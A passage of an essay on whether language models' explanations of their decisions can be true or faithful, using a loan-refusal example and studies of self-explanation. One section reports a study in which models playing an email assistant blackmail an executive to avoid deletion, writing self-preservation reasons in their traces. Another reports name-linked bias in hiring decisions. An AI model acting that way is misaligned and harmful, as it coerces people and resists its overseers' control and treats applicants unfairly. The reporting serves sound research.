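The ceiling also disappears if the letters claim only that each factor was *a* reason. Eight letters would then cite income and debt, and two would cite income and length of employment. All ten would be true if the classifier had counted all three factors against the applicant. If it had ignored length of employment, only the eight that cite debt would be fully true. But a letter that called income the *only* reason would conflict with the others.

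The same reasoning applies to Shergadwala's judges and the 200-word limit. The largest group contained 19% of the justifications, so if each group gave a different word count, at most 19% could have been exactly right. But when the judges cited different words as evidence of action-oriented language, all of their justifications could have been right, because a text can contain all of those words.

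A bank could therefore remove much of the conflict by asking for the factors that counted against the applicant without ranking them. But Regulation B requires the *principal* reasons, and an applicant who can change only one thing will want to know which factor matters most. If the bank needs a ranking, calculating it from the classifier would be better than having the language model generate it.

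### True, but not thanks to the explainer

Whether a letter is true is separate from whether the applicant is entitled to rely on it. Suppose a bank employee writes "income", "debt" and "employment" on slips of paper and draws one at random. If the employee draws "income" and income was the main reason for the classifier's decision, the slip is correct, because the draw doesn't change what the classifier did. But the applicant would have no good reason to believe the slip, since it was chosen by chance.

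One fault on Lewis's list is that the information in an explanation may be correct, "but not thanks to the explainer", who did not know it and had no very good reason to believe it. Lewis considers such an explanation less than fully satisfactory.

Making the procedure deterministic wouldn't help. A bank that printed "income" in every refusal letter would pass any test of reproducibility, but its letters would be no more trustworthy than the slips. A system that named the true main reason in 90% of runs and picked another factor at random in the rest would fail the identity requirement. Yet an applicant would have much better reason to rely on it, because its letters would usually change if the classifier's reasons changed.

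Variation from run to run still counts against the bank's letters. The classifier's reasons stayed the same across the ten requests, so the differences between the letters came from something other than the classifier. An applicant who knew that the next letter might name debt would have good reason to trust the current one less. The 50% ceiling supports this caution because it means the procedure often gets this applicant's main reason wrong, whichever reason is the true one.

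Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, describe a man who tosses a coin every morning and wears a suit only if it lands heads. His clothes seem random only to people who did not see the toss. Similarly, if only deterministic procedures could produce explanations, a letter from a seeded language model would be an explanation for an engineer who knew the seed but not for the applicant. It seems more natural to say that the letter is equally true or false for both, but that they have different evidence about it.

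Floridi and colleagues also describe an older distinction in the philosophy of science between coming up with a hypothesis and testing it. They argue that language models seem to do only the first, unless other systems check the results. Randomness does little harm at that stage, since a good hypothesis can come from anywhere. A bank could have a language model draft a letter, test each claim against the classifier, and discard the letter if a claim fails. The letters might still vary, but the applicant would have a reason to trust the one they received. Such tests also have problems, especially when the model is explaining itself.

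Even if every letter is true, variation lets the bank choose which one to send. Bove and colleagues point out that an organisation whose interests differ from the user's could select whichever explanation suits it. The bank might generate ten letters and send the one least likely to provoke a complaint. Forcing the software to return identical text would not entirely prevent this, because an employee could change the prompt or the seed. A record of every letter the bank generated, including unsent ones, would make the practice easier to detect.

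### Is the real fault a lack of access?

Some arguments that language models can't explain decisions don't rely on randomness. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) starts from what happens when a user asks a model to explain its previous answer. The model runs again and predicts a text that fits the request, without looking up the training data, parameters or internal activity behind that answer. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt can affect both, but according to Sarkar, the explanation still isn't grounded in the mechanism that produced the answer.

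Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. He contrasts them with "mechanismal explanations", such as LIME and SHAP, which represent facts about how a model reached its output. His objection is very different from the identity requirement. LIME broke Honegger's identity axiom in every test case, but Sarkar still counts it as a real explanation. A language model's account of its own answer would be an exoplanation even if it were identical on every run.

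Part of Sarkar's claim is too strong. He writes that if a model can't access the information about its prediction process, it is "theoretically impossible" for its explanation to reflect that process, "accurately or otherwise". But an outsider can guess correctly, and someone who has seen many refusals can guess well fairly often. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations did help other models predict a model's decisions, which would be surprising if the explanations had no connection to its behaviour. Lack of access is a better reason not to rely on an unchecked explanation than to think it can't be true.

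The bank's language model has even less to work with than the models Sarkar discusses, because it is explaining another program's decision and the employee has given it only the application and the result. The bank could also give it influence scores calculated from the classifier, but these won't help if the language model doesn't use them, as happened in the credit-risk case in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*.

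Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a related argument about language models that explain human decisions. Wang separates three achievements that researchers often run together:

| Achievement | What counts as evidence for it |
|---|---|
| predicting a decision | the model gets new choices right |
| generating a rationale | readers find the account coherent and plausible |
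| explaining a decision | the account matches what shaped the decision, and tests rule out a mere rationalisation |

A system could predict people's choices and attach a persuasive story to each prediction without identifying why they made those choices. Wang therefore asks researchers to specify what the explanation is meant to be about, rule out simpler systems that only rationalise, choose tests that suit the claim, and limit the claim to what they tested. These four requirements do not include producing the same text on repeated runs.

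Wang's comparison with simpler systems is easy to apply to the bank. The rival explanation for a convincing letter is that the language model saw the outcome and wrote a plausible story to fit it, which is what actually happens in the loan example. Ten identical letters would not count against this explanation, because the model could write the same story each time.

### People also explain without seeing the mechanism

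One reply to Sarkar and Wang is that people would fail the same test. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which people gave reasons for their own behaviour that did not match its causes. In one, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

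Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with common beliefs about what usually causes such behaviour. In some experiments, outsiders who knew only the situation gave much the same reasons as the participants. Wang also cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices after experimenters had secretly changed the outcome. Sarkar accepts that people rarely mention neurons when they explain what they did, yet their explanations are usually good enough for everyday conversation.

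The last of these points is a good one. A refused applicant needs to know which factors counted against them and what would have changed the result, not the classifier's internal parameters. The bank can find this out by rerunning the classifier on altered applications, without interpreting its inner workings. So it would be unreasonable to reject a letter merely because it doesn't describe the mechanism in detail.

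The comparison with people doesn't justify ungrounded explanations, however, because the shoppers' reasons were wrong. If a language model explains decisions the way the shoppers explained their choice of stockings, that is a reason to be more sceptical of people, but it doesn't make the model's account true.

People also have information about their own decisions that the bank's language model lacks about the classifier's. Nisbett and Wilson did not deny that people can report what they were paying attention to or planning at the time. A loan officer who remembered never looking at the page about employment could truthfully rule it out as a conscious consideration. The bank's language model played no part in the classifier's decision, so it has no memory of it. It is closer to the outsiders in the experiments, who inferred plausible reasons from a description of the situation.

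A loan officer can remember the reason they gave for a decision, so a manager can ask about it a week later and point out the inconsistency if the officer approves the next applicant with the same problem. The bank's model starts each request without its earlier letters unless someone includes them in the prompt, so a reason it gives in one letter does not constrain the next. Memory makes the officer's account easier to challenge, but it doesn't make the account correct, because an officer who invented a reason may keep repeating it.

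Sarkar still sees a use for exoplanations as material for critical thinking, provided the software tells users they are not explanations of its behaviour. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for a human decision-maker to evaluate. They consider variation essential for this, because different models can raise different points for and against a decision. An undecided loan officer could benefit from reading all ten texts. But the refused applicant is trying to work out what to change before reapplying, and Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

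## What can be explained when the decision itself was partly random?

So far the classifier has made the decision, so the bank's letters were all about a refusal that would have happened on any run. Suppose the bank drops the classifier and lets the language model decide. The model reads the application, writes a reasoning trace and ends with "approve" or "refuse". On this application it refuses in 30% of runs. The bank ran the model once, the model refused, and the applicant wants to know why.

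Approval was more than twice as likely as refusal, so nothing about the model or the application shows that the refusal had to happen. Philosophers of science have long argued over similar cases, such as the decay of a radioactive atom.

### Explaining an improbable event

Carl Hempel held that a statistical explanation must show that the event was to be expected. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, illustrates this with glandular fever, which causes swollen lymph glands in 99% of cases. If Jones catches it, Hempel can use the 99% figure to explain why his glands swell, but has no explanation if they don't. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, puts Hempel's minimum at a probability above 0.5. By that standard, the bank might explain an approval but could never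 explain this refusal.

Railton objects to Hempel's rule that an explanation must show the outcome was highly probable. His example is a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. If the spin explains why the wheel stopped on red, it should also explain a rare stop on black, because the same process produced both. Hempel's rule also rules out explaining why the wheel halted at any particular stop, since each has a probability of only 1%. Sober agrees and adds an example from genetics. Two parents who each carry one copy of a gene variant have a 25% chance of having a child with two copies, and the mechanism of inheritance explains that outcome when it occurs.

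Richard Jeffrey, whom Railton quotes, concluded that what people understand in such cases is the process, and that "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". He made an exception for outcomes so probable that anyone could treat them as certain. Railton drops the exception and turns the idea into a procedure. Applied to the loan, it has four steps:

1. Derive from an account of the mechanism that the model refuses applications like this one with probability 0.3.
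2. Establish that this was the application the model received.
3. Conclude that this run had a 0.3 probability of ending in refusal.
4. Add that it did end in refusal.

Railton's example is a uranium-238 nucleus. These nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance that one decays in any given second is tiny, but physics can explain the decay when it happens. The fourth step is needed, even though it looks trivial, because the first three explain only why the refusal had a probability of 0.3. Even with all four steps, the account doesn't show that the refusal was inevitable or likely, because it was neither. Railton thinks that anyone who still wants a reason why one possibility happened and not the other is asking for "chances without chance".

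The probability must also be correct for the individual case. Suppose the bank's employees use two prompts equally often, and the model refuses this applicant 10% of the time with one and 50% of the time with the other. The overall refusal rate is 30%, but no single run had a 30% chance of refusal. For Railton, an explanation that used this figure would be false, however well it predicted the number of refusals.

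Railton also requires the process to be genuinely random, but most computers use pseudo-random numbers, which a deterministic formula calculates from a seed. If the bank had logged the seed and everything else that affected the run, it could in principle show that the refusal was inevitable. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Sander Beckers argues for treating the draw as random anyway. If the software takes its seed from the clock, what the model would have done can depend on whether it was Tuesday or Wednesday, and few people who ask about the model's behaviour want to know that. A letter citing the seed would be accurate but would give the applicant nothing to act on.

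### Why refusal and not approval?

Lewis accepted that chance events have causes. On his account, one event causes another if the second would have been much less probable without the first. Suppose the model would have refused this applicant only 2% of the time without the debt, and that the debt made refusal much more likely, though still less likely than approval. The debt is then a cause of the refusal, and the bank can truthfully cite it.

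"Why did the model refuse instead of approving?" is harder to answer. Lewis says such a question asks how the event's actual causal history differs from the history its alternative would have had. He explains that he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains doesn't answer the question, because it would also have been part of the history of a trip to the other places. If the bank's model had approved the loan, the same application, model and probabilities would have come before the approval, so luck seems to be the only thing left to cite.

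Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, describes the dilemma Lewis was trying to escape. If chance events have no explanation, people must give up many ordinary explanations, and if they do have one, people may have to revise their idea of chance. Lewis responded by separating the question of why an event happened, which has an answer even when chance was involved, from the question of why it happened rather than its alternative.

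Lewis's own definitions may not support this. The debt made approval less likely, so by his test it would not have directly caused an approval. The debt therefore appears to be part of the causal history of the refusal but not of an approval, which is the kind of difference needed to answer the question.

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, argues that the compromise is untenable. If someone can explain a chance event at all, they can also explain why it happened and a given alternative did not. As Sober reports it, Hitchcock counts a factor X as relevant to why E happened rather than A when

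Pr(E | X, B, and either E or A) ≠ Pr(E | B, and either E or A)

In the loan case, E is refusal, A is approval, X is the applicant's debt and B, the background information, is the rest of the application. Since the model must either refuse or approve, the formula reduces to whether specifying the debt changes the probability of refusal. If that probability is 0.1 when the debt is left open and 0.3 once it is specified, the debt is relevant.

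Sober replies that this test of relevance is too easy to pass. The same debt changes the probability of approval from 0.9 to 0.7, so if the model had approved the loan, the test would have counted the debt as just as relevant to why it approved instead of refusing. Sober therefore also requires the cited causes to make what happened more probable than the alternative. If someone draws a green ball at random from an urn with 20% green and 80% red balls, the urn's contents can explain why the ball was green and not purple, but not why it was green and not red. Likewise, the application can't explain why the model refused instead of approving, because it made refusal less probable (0.3) than approval (0.7). When there are only two possible outcomes, this condition brings back Hempel's threshold of 0.5, though only for contrastive questions.

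Sober's condition seems right for the question as asked. A letter saying that the debt led the model to refuse *instead of approving* would suggest that the debt made the difference, when most runs with the same debt ended in approval. But the applicant can ask a different contrastive question: why does the model refuse their application 30% of the time and a neighbour's only 2% of the time? The answer doesn't involve chance, because the model and the two applications fix both probabilities.

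### The tendency and the single run

The bank can therefore explain two things: the model's tendency to refuse this application, and the refusal that actually happened.

| | The tendency | This refusal |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | 30% of runs on this application end in refusal | one run ended in refusal |
| Is it the same on every run? | yes | no |
| Main evidence | many runs on the original and altered applications | what happened during that run |
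| Example of an answer | without the debt, the refusal rate would be 2% | the reasoning trace raised the debt early and never returned to the income |

"The model refused the loan because of your debt" could explain one run of the model or describe how it generally treats people with that level of debt. An applicant would probably assume the general meaning, even if the bank had only looked at the trace from one run.

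Two letters that give different reasons can both be true if each describes its own run, because the model may have reached the same decision by two routes. For example, both runs might refuse the loan, with one trace focusing mostly on debt and the other on length of employment. The classifier's ten letters all described one fixed decision, so at most half could be right about the main reason. Thirty letters about thirty separate refusals could all be true, but they could also all be false, because a trace can leave out what influenced the decision.

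The ceiling applies again if the employee picks one refusal and asks ten times why *that* run ended in a refusal. Chance helped produce the decision, but once the run is over, its history is as fixed as the classifier's. The ceiling also applies to letters about the tendency to refuse. If one letter says that debt raises the refusal rate most and another says employment does, they can't both be right, provided they measure "most" in the same way.

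Some contradictions between runs are about the facts of the case, not about why the model decided as it did. If the applicant's income meets the bank's minimum according to one trace but not according to another, one of them is wrong about the applicant. Both may still show accurately what led to the decision on their own run, since a mistaken belief can cause a refusal as easily as a correct one.

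Lewis allows a kind of explanation that falls between explaining a single run and reporting the overall rate. People can explain a kind of event, as meteorologists do with storms, by describing what its instances have in common, even if the description doesn't fit all of them. The bank could report that most of the runs that ended in refusal of this application included an initial comparison of the debt with the income. It would need many runs to establish this, as it would for the refusal rate.

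### Would a higher income have changed the decision?

The bank could answer this question for the classifier by rerunning it once with a higher income, but for the language model it needs to know the refusal rate at each income, and even that may not be enough.

Suppose the bank makes many runs and finds that a higher income moves the refusal probability from 0.3 to 0.5. (This would be perverse but possible, for instance if the higher figure looked implausible for the applicant's job.) These two figures don't settle what would have happened on the run that refused. Imagine that the software draws a hidden number from 1 to 10 at the start of each run, and that this number and the application together determine the decision. Two versions of the software would fit the figures:

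| | Refuses at the actual income if the number is | Refuses at the higher income if the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Version B | 1 to 3 | 6 to 10 |

Both versions refuse 30% of the time at the actual income and 50% at the higher one. Since the run ended in refusal, the hidden number must have been 1, 2 or 3. With that number, the model would certainly have refused at the higher income in version A and certainly have approved in version B. More runs wouldn't show which version is correct, because the bank can't see the number and each run combines it with only one income. The example adapts one by Beckers, who concludes that the observed probabilities can leave the answer completely open.

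In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) solve the problem by specifying how the software draws tokens. Their program adds random noise to the tokens' scores, much as SGLang does with a seed, and stores the state of the random number generator. A user can then change a word and regenerate the rest with the same noise.

The noise they use guarantees what they call counterfactual stability. The token the model originally picked stays picked unless some other token's probability has grown by a larger factor. If the model picked "A" when the probabilities of "A" and "B" were 0.6 and 0.4, it will pick "A" again when they are 0.7 and 0.3. If we treat the loan decision as a single token, the probability of "refuse" grows by a factor of 1.67 while that of "approve" shrinks, so the refusal would certainly have stood, as in version A.

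Chatzi and colleagues tried this on a story that Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, had written about a Captain Lyra. When they renamed her Maeve and used fresh noise, the story diverged within a few words. With the original noise, it kept most of its opening but now ended happily, which shows that a name can affect the plot even when the noise stays the same. They also had the model invent 114 people with census details, then changed each person's sex. For most of the men, the model would have generated the same or a lower income had they been women, and for most of the women, the same or a higher income had they been men. Comparing the original median incomes of men and women would have missed this, because they were identical.

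*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of noise but infers it from the finished text, so nobody has to store it beforehand.

Beckers disputes that holding the noise fixed gives the general meaning of "what would have happened". If a language model is supposed to be random, there is no hidden number that would have stayed the same when the income changed. To find out what the model would have done, the bank runs it on the changed application. Beckers therefore concludes that the model would have refused the loan with a probability of 0.5. Its refusal of the real application doesn't change that probability.

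Beckers describes a system that picks a number from 1 to 1,000, each with equal probability, whichever of two inputs it receives. On the first input it picked 1. Counterfactual stability implies that it would certainly have picked 1 on the second input too, while Beckers puts the chance at one in 1,000. If the pick is really random, Beckers' answer is much more natural, since the first result doesn't seem to be evidence about a draw that never took place. Chatzi and colleagues themselves acknowledge that stability doesn't suit every application.

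In a more ordinary case, a higher income would reduce the refusal probability, say to 0.1. These are the answers the different approaches give for a run that refused, again treating the decision as one token:

| Refusal probability at the higher income | Chance of refusal that hidden-noise models allow | With the noise of Chatzi and colleagues | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
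| 0.1 | anything from 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.1 |

The figure of 1/3 applies if the bank doesn't have the stored noise. If it does, the program gives a definite yes or no.

An applicant deciding whether to find a better-paid job and reapply should use Beckers' figure, because a new application gets a new random draw. Even customers of a commercial model can estimate this figure by running the model many times with the higher income. Beckers adds that a method that favours keeping the original outcome is poorly suited to finding changes that would reverse it. Fixed noise is more useful for comparing two versions of a text without new random variation, as in the census experiment.

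Fixed noise has a further problem when a token's meaning depends on its context. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine a model playing an adventure game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. They ask whether it would also have been cautious if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. A method that works on tokens makes "2" more likely because the model picked it before, so it treats hiding from the bear as evidence that the model would face the lion. Pona and colleagues instead classify each action by its meaning, here cautious or courageous, and reason about the classes. An expert can define the classes, or another language model can find them, and the method needs no access to the model's internals.

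### Finding the steps that mattered

A reasoning trace provides some evidence about a single run, but the sentences that look most important may not have influenced the decision. One way to check is to cut the trace off after a given sentence, let the model write the rest many times, and count how often it refuses. The effect of a sentence sᵢ is then

effect(sᵢ) = p(refuse | s₁ … sᵢ) − p(refuse | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)

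An imaginary trace for the loan might give these results:

| Trace so far ends with | Refusal probability | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.30 | |
| "The income covers the repayments." | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| "But the existing debt is very high." | 0.75 | +0.55 |
| "The applicant is also new to the job." | 0.95 | +0.20 |
| "I should therefore refuse." | 0.99 | +0.04 |
| the refusal itself | 1.00 | +0.01 |

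The effects add up to 0.70, the increase from the original probability of 0.3 to certainty. Most of that increase comes from the sentence about debt. The sentence that announces the refusal adds almost nothing, because the outcome was nearly certain by then.

A table like this can also meet Sober's condition. The application alone made refusal less likely than approval, but adding the sentence about debt made refusal three times as likely as approval. The bank could therefore cite that sentence to explain why this run ended in refusal rather than approval, although whether the model wrote the sentence would still depend partly on chance.

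*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of resampling to four open-weight reasoning models. In the test scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to delete it and is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 traces per model that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Some traces contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

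The model may make the same point again after a sentence is removed, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace, and counted how many attempts this took. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, fewer than any other type of sentence needed, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan for blackmail had a larger effect. The researchers caution that they tested only written text, so they can't rule out a motive that the model never wrote down.

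They also tested the effect of editing a trace by hand. Inserting a sentence meant to discourage blackmail, whether handwritten or taken from another trace, usually had little effect. Resampling until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning had much larger effects, and in some cases blackmail stopped entirely. A bank that tested a trace by typing in its own sentence about debt could therefore wrongly conclude that debt didn't matter.

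The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 50 sentences takes 5,000 partial runs. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring, so a bank might use it for disputed refusals but is unlikely to use it for every letter.

Their experiment on job applications is the closest to the loan example. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. The researchers chose eight prompts where its answer varied from run to run, averaging 46.3% "yes". They gave each résumé four names, typical of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name. They then resampled once from every sentence and grouped similar sentences to estimate the effect of a type of statement across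 many runs.

Statements that the candidate was overqualified were among those that pushed the model most strongly towards "no". Statements about skills unrelated to the job, such as being bilingual, often hurt the candidate too. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had very little effect of its own, so counting which sentences accompany a rejection would have overstated its influence.

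The names also affected the decisions, although models almost never mention race or gender as a reason. Macar and colleagues compared the traces for Black women and White men, whose interview rates differed most. On average, differences in which types of sentence appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The name seems to have affected decisions mostly by changing how often the model raised ordinary considerations. A rejection letter citing overqualification could therefore be true of that run, even though the name helped to explain why the model rejected candidates like the recipient more or less often than others with the same résumé.

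## Is a reproducible explanation more likely to be faithful?

The easiest way to make explanations reproducible is to ignore the case being explained. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, point out that a method that gives every case the same explanation would be perfectly stable, "no matter how wrong it is". They were discussing a measure that compares a case with similar ones:

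instability(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here E(x) is the explanation of case x, and x′ is any nearby case. If the explanation never changes, the numerator is zero. A rerun test has the same weakness, so a bank that printed "income" in every refusal letter would get a perfect score on both tests.

Laugel and colleagues also describe the opposite situation, in which neighbouring cases get very different explanations for a good reason. Two almost identical applicants might be refused for different reasons, one because their income is just too low and the other because their debt is just over the limit. A faithful method should explain these refusals differently, but the measure would give it a worse score for doing so.

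Reproducibility and faithfulness can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible | a program that reads the missing points off a points system | a template that names income in every letter |
| Not reproducible | a model that cites one of several real causes, and not always the same one | an employee who draws a factor at random |

The public housing applicant in Arunkumar V's study could have received the kind of explanation in the lower left cell, because either the assets or the home was enough to deny the application. But the table doesn't show how common each combination is. If reproducible explanations were usually faithful, the bank could use a cheap rerun test instead of the more expensive tests of faithfulness.

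### Steadier explanations that still left out important factors

Pawar and colleagues at the US bank BNY first made their models' explanations much more reproducible, then tested whether they were accurate. They used two tasks with 100 invented cases each. In one, a model read a client's profile with 18 fields, such as age, income and financial goals, and picked one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a chatbot prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt contained three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to get around a model's safety rules (a jailbreak). The model also listed, in order, the three factors that it said had influenced it most.

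They ran eight setups at temperature zero: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort.

In a preliminary test, the researchers sent the same input again and counted how many of the three listed factors had changed. When models named factors in their own words, the average share that changed was 0.929 for advisors and 0.858 for risk ratings. When models had to choose from a fixed list of names, it fell to 0.235 and 0.240. Part of this drop comes from counting paraphrases as changes, since models can't paraphrase when they choose from a fixed list. Even with the list, almost a quarter of the factors changed at temperature zero.

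To find out which factors really influenced a decision, Pawar and colleagues changed the inputs and watched the outputs. They measured the necessity of a factor in three steps:

1. They changed that factor and left everything else alone. A client who rated the importance of retirement planning at 3 out of 10 would now rate it at 8. In the risk task, they deleted the risky passage.
2. They sent the altered input to the model three times.
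3. They calculated the share of valid responses in which the decision differed from the original one.

To measure sufficiency, they kept one factor, replaced the client's other 17 fields with "[UNKNOWN]" or deleted the other risky passages, and calculated how often the model still made its original decision. For example, age would have a necessity score of 0.67 if changing a client's age led to a different advisor in two runs out of three, and a sufficiency score of 0.33 if age alone led to the original advisor in one run out of three.

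| Average over the eight setups | Advisor choice | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Left out a factor with higher necessity than one they cited | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Left out a factor with higher sufficiency than one they cited | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Random orders would average a correlation of 0. With three factors and no ties, a list with one neighbouring pair swapped scores 0.5. The advisor explanations averaged below 0.5.

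The omission rates are probably too high. Each comparison is between the strongest uncited factor and the weakest cited one, and each score comes from only three runs, so chance would produce some apparent omissions. In the advisor task, the strongest uncited factor is also picked from 15, whereas a risky prompt has at most one or two. Still, the three cited factors in the advisor task averaged 0.584 in necessity, and the three strongest uncited factors averaged 0.561. The models mostly cited factors that mattered, but they left out others that mattered about as much.

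The scores also depend on how drastically the researchers change the input, so a factor is necessary only relative to a particular change. In a check on two of the models, the top-ranked risk factor had a necessity of 0.706 when they replaced the passage with one about a different kind of risk, but only 0.311 when they replaced it with another about the same kind.

Pawar and colleagues did not measure necessity for the freely worded explanations, so their study can't show whether the fixed list made explanations more faithful. It does show that explanations can be fairly consistent and still match a model's behaviour only loosely.

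Agreement between models was also weak evidence that their explanations were faithful. On the advisor task, the four GPT-5.4 setups cited mostly the same factors, with an average overlap of 0.827, and their agreement on the order of the shared factors was 0.936. But their correlations between stated order and necessity ranged from only 0.194 to 0.452.

Some of the errors also look systematic. When a prompt contained a jailbreak attempt, the models cited it more often than they cited any other kind of risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the rating more. Perhaps the models named whatever seemed most serious, in which case asking them again would usually produce the same mistake.

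More reasoning did reduce one kind of error, which was leaving out a factor with a higher sufficiency score than one the explanation cited. Without reasoning, 76% of GPT-5.4's advisor explanations had this error, compared with 40% at the highest reasoning level. The order of the cited factors did not improve as steadily.

### What an observer learns from a single explanation

An explanation that a model sampled once may still be informative. Mayne and colleagues, who had other language models act as observers and predict a model's decisions with and without its self-explanations, score the benefit as

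gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is its accuracy with it. For Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%. The explanations therefore removed 10.3 of the 28.8 percentage points of error, a gain of about 36%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations misled the observer on average.

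The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. For six of the datasets, both cases in a pair were real entries that differed in at most two features. Changing one feature at a time can produce impossible people, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40, and a model's answer about her might reveal little about how it answers for real patients.

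The gain varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, where the explanations of several small models made predictions worse.

Self-explanations might help just because any sensible text tells the observer what to pay attention to. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer:

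| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was more useful than a replacement in every family, and the differences are statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the replacement explanations still provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, so a competent outsider's plausible guess could have taught the observers most of what they learned. The results are evidence of self-knowledge, but its effect is small.

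One of their examples shows why the remaining difference can matter. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5 emphasised that she had a low salary and an entry-level job despite her age and degree. The researchers then presented an otherwise similar employee who had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, and Sonnet 4.5 predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted both answers correctly from each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations. Each explanation was therefore informative about the model that wrote it, even though both explained the same prediction.

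### Helpful, but not enough to determine the decision

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, set a stricter standard. They ask whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the model's output. Their metric, SCSuff, uses the same language model throughout:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It explains its answer.
3. It receives the explanation and writes other inputs that could have led to the same explanation.
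4. It answers these new inputs.
5. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one, as probability distributions.

Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant and outputs the explanation that the debt was too high. It then generates hypothetical applicants who fit this explanation. If it refuses them at the same rate, the explanation is sufficient. If it approves those with high incomes, the explanation left out income, which also mattered.

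The result can depend on which applicants the model generates. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if a model's output can vary among inputs that share an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, "the debt was too high" might fully explain refusals among people on low incomes but not among applicants in general. Having the model generate the alternatives is meant to capture its own assumptions about which inputs are likely, which should make the test easier to pass. Nguyen and colleagues still found that explanations were generally insufficient.

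This doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues' results. An explanation that corrects a third of an observer's mistakes is useful, but it leaves two thirds uncorrected. An applicant could reasonably treat such an explanation as a clue about what to change, but couldn't rely on the change working.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared sufficiency with output entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its answer, and found only a weak correlation. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether consistency and faithfulness go together, although it concerns the consistency of answers, not explanations. A bank could not assume that a model explains its decisions well just because it almost always decides the same case the same way.

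The correlation with model size was weak too. Results from other studies of size are mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models were better at naming input changes that would alter their own decisions. Mayne and colleagues found that small open-weight models improved with size, but they saw no clear trend among the commercial ones.

Naming such a change is a demanding test because the change should both work and be small. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes a trade-off between these two aims. By default, models tended to propose changes that worked but were trivial, as if the bank told an applicant that an income of a million a year would have led to approval. At worst, the proposals misrepresented how the model behaved.

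Prompting can also make such explanations look better without making them more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested a prompt that guided models with rationales. The models then proposed changes that were smaller and closer to what people would have pointed to, but less faithful. A bank that adjusted its prompt until the letters looked tidy and consistent could have the same problem.

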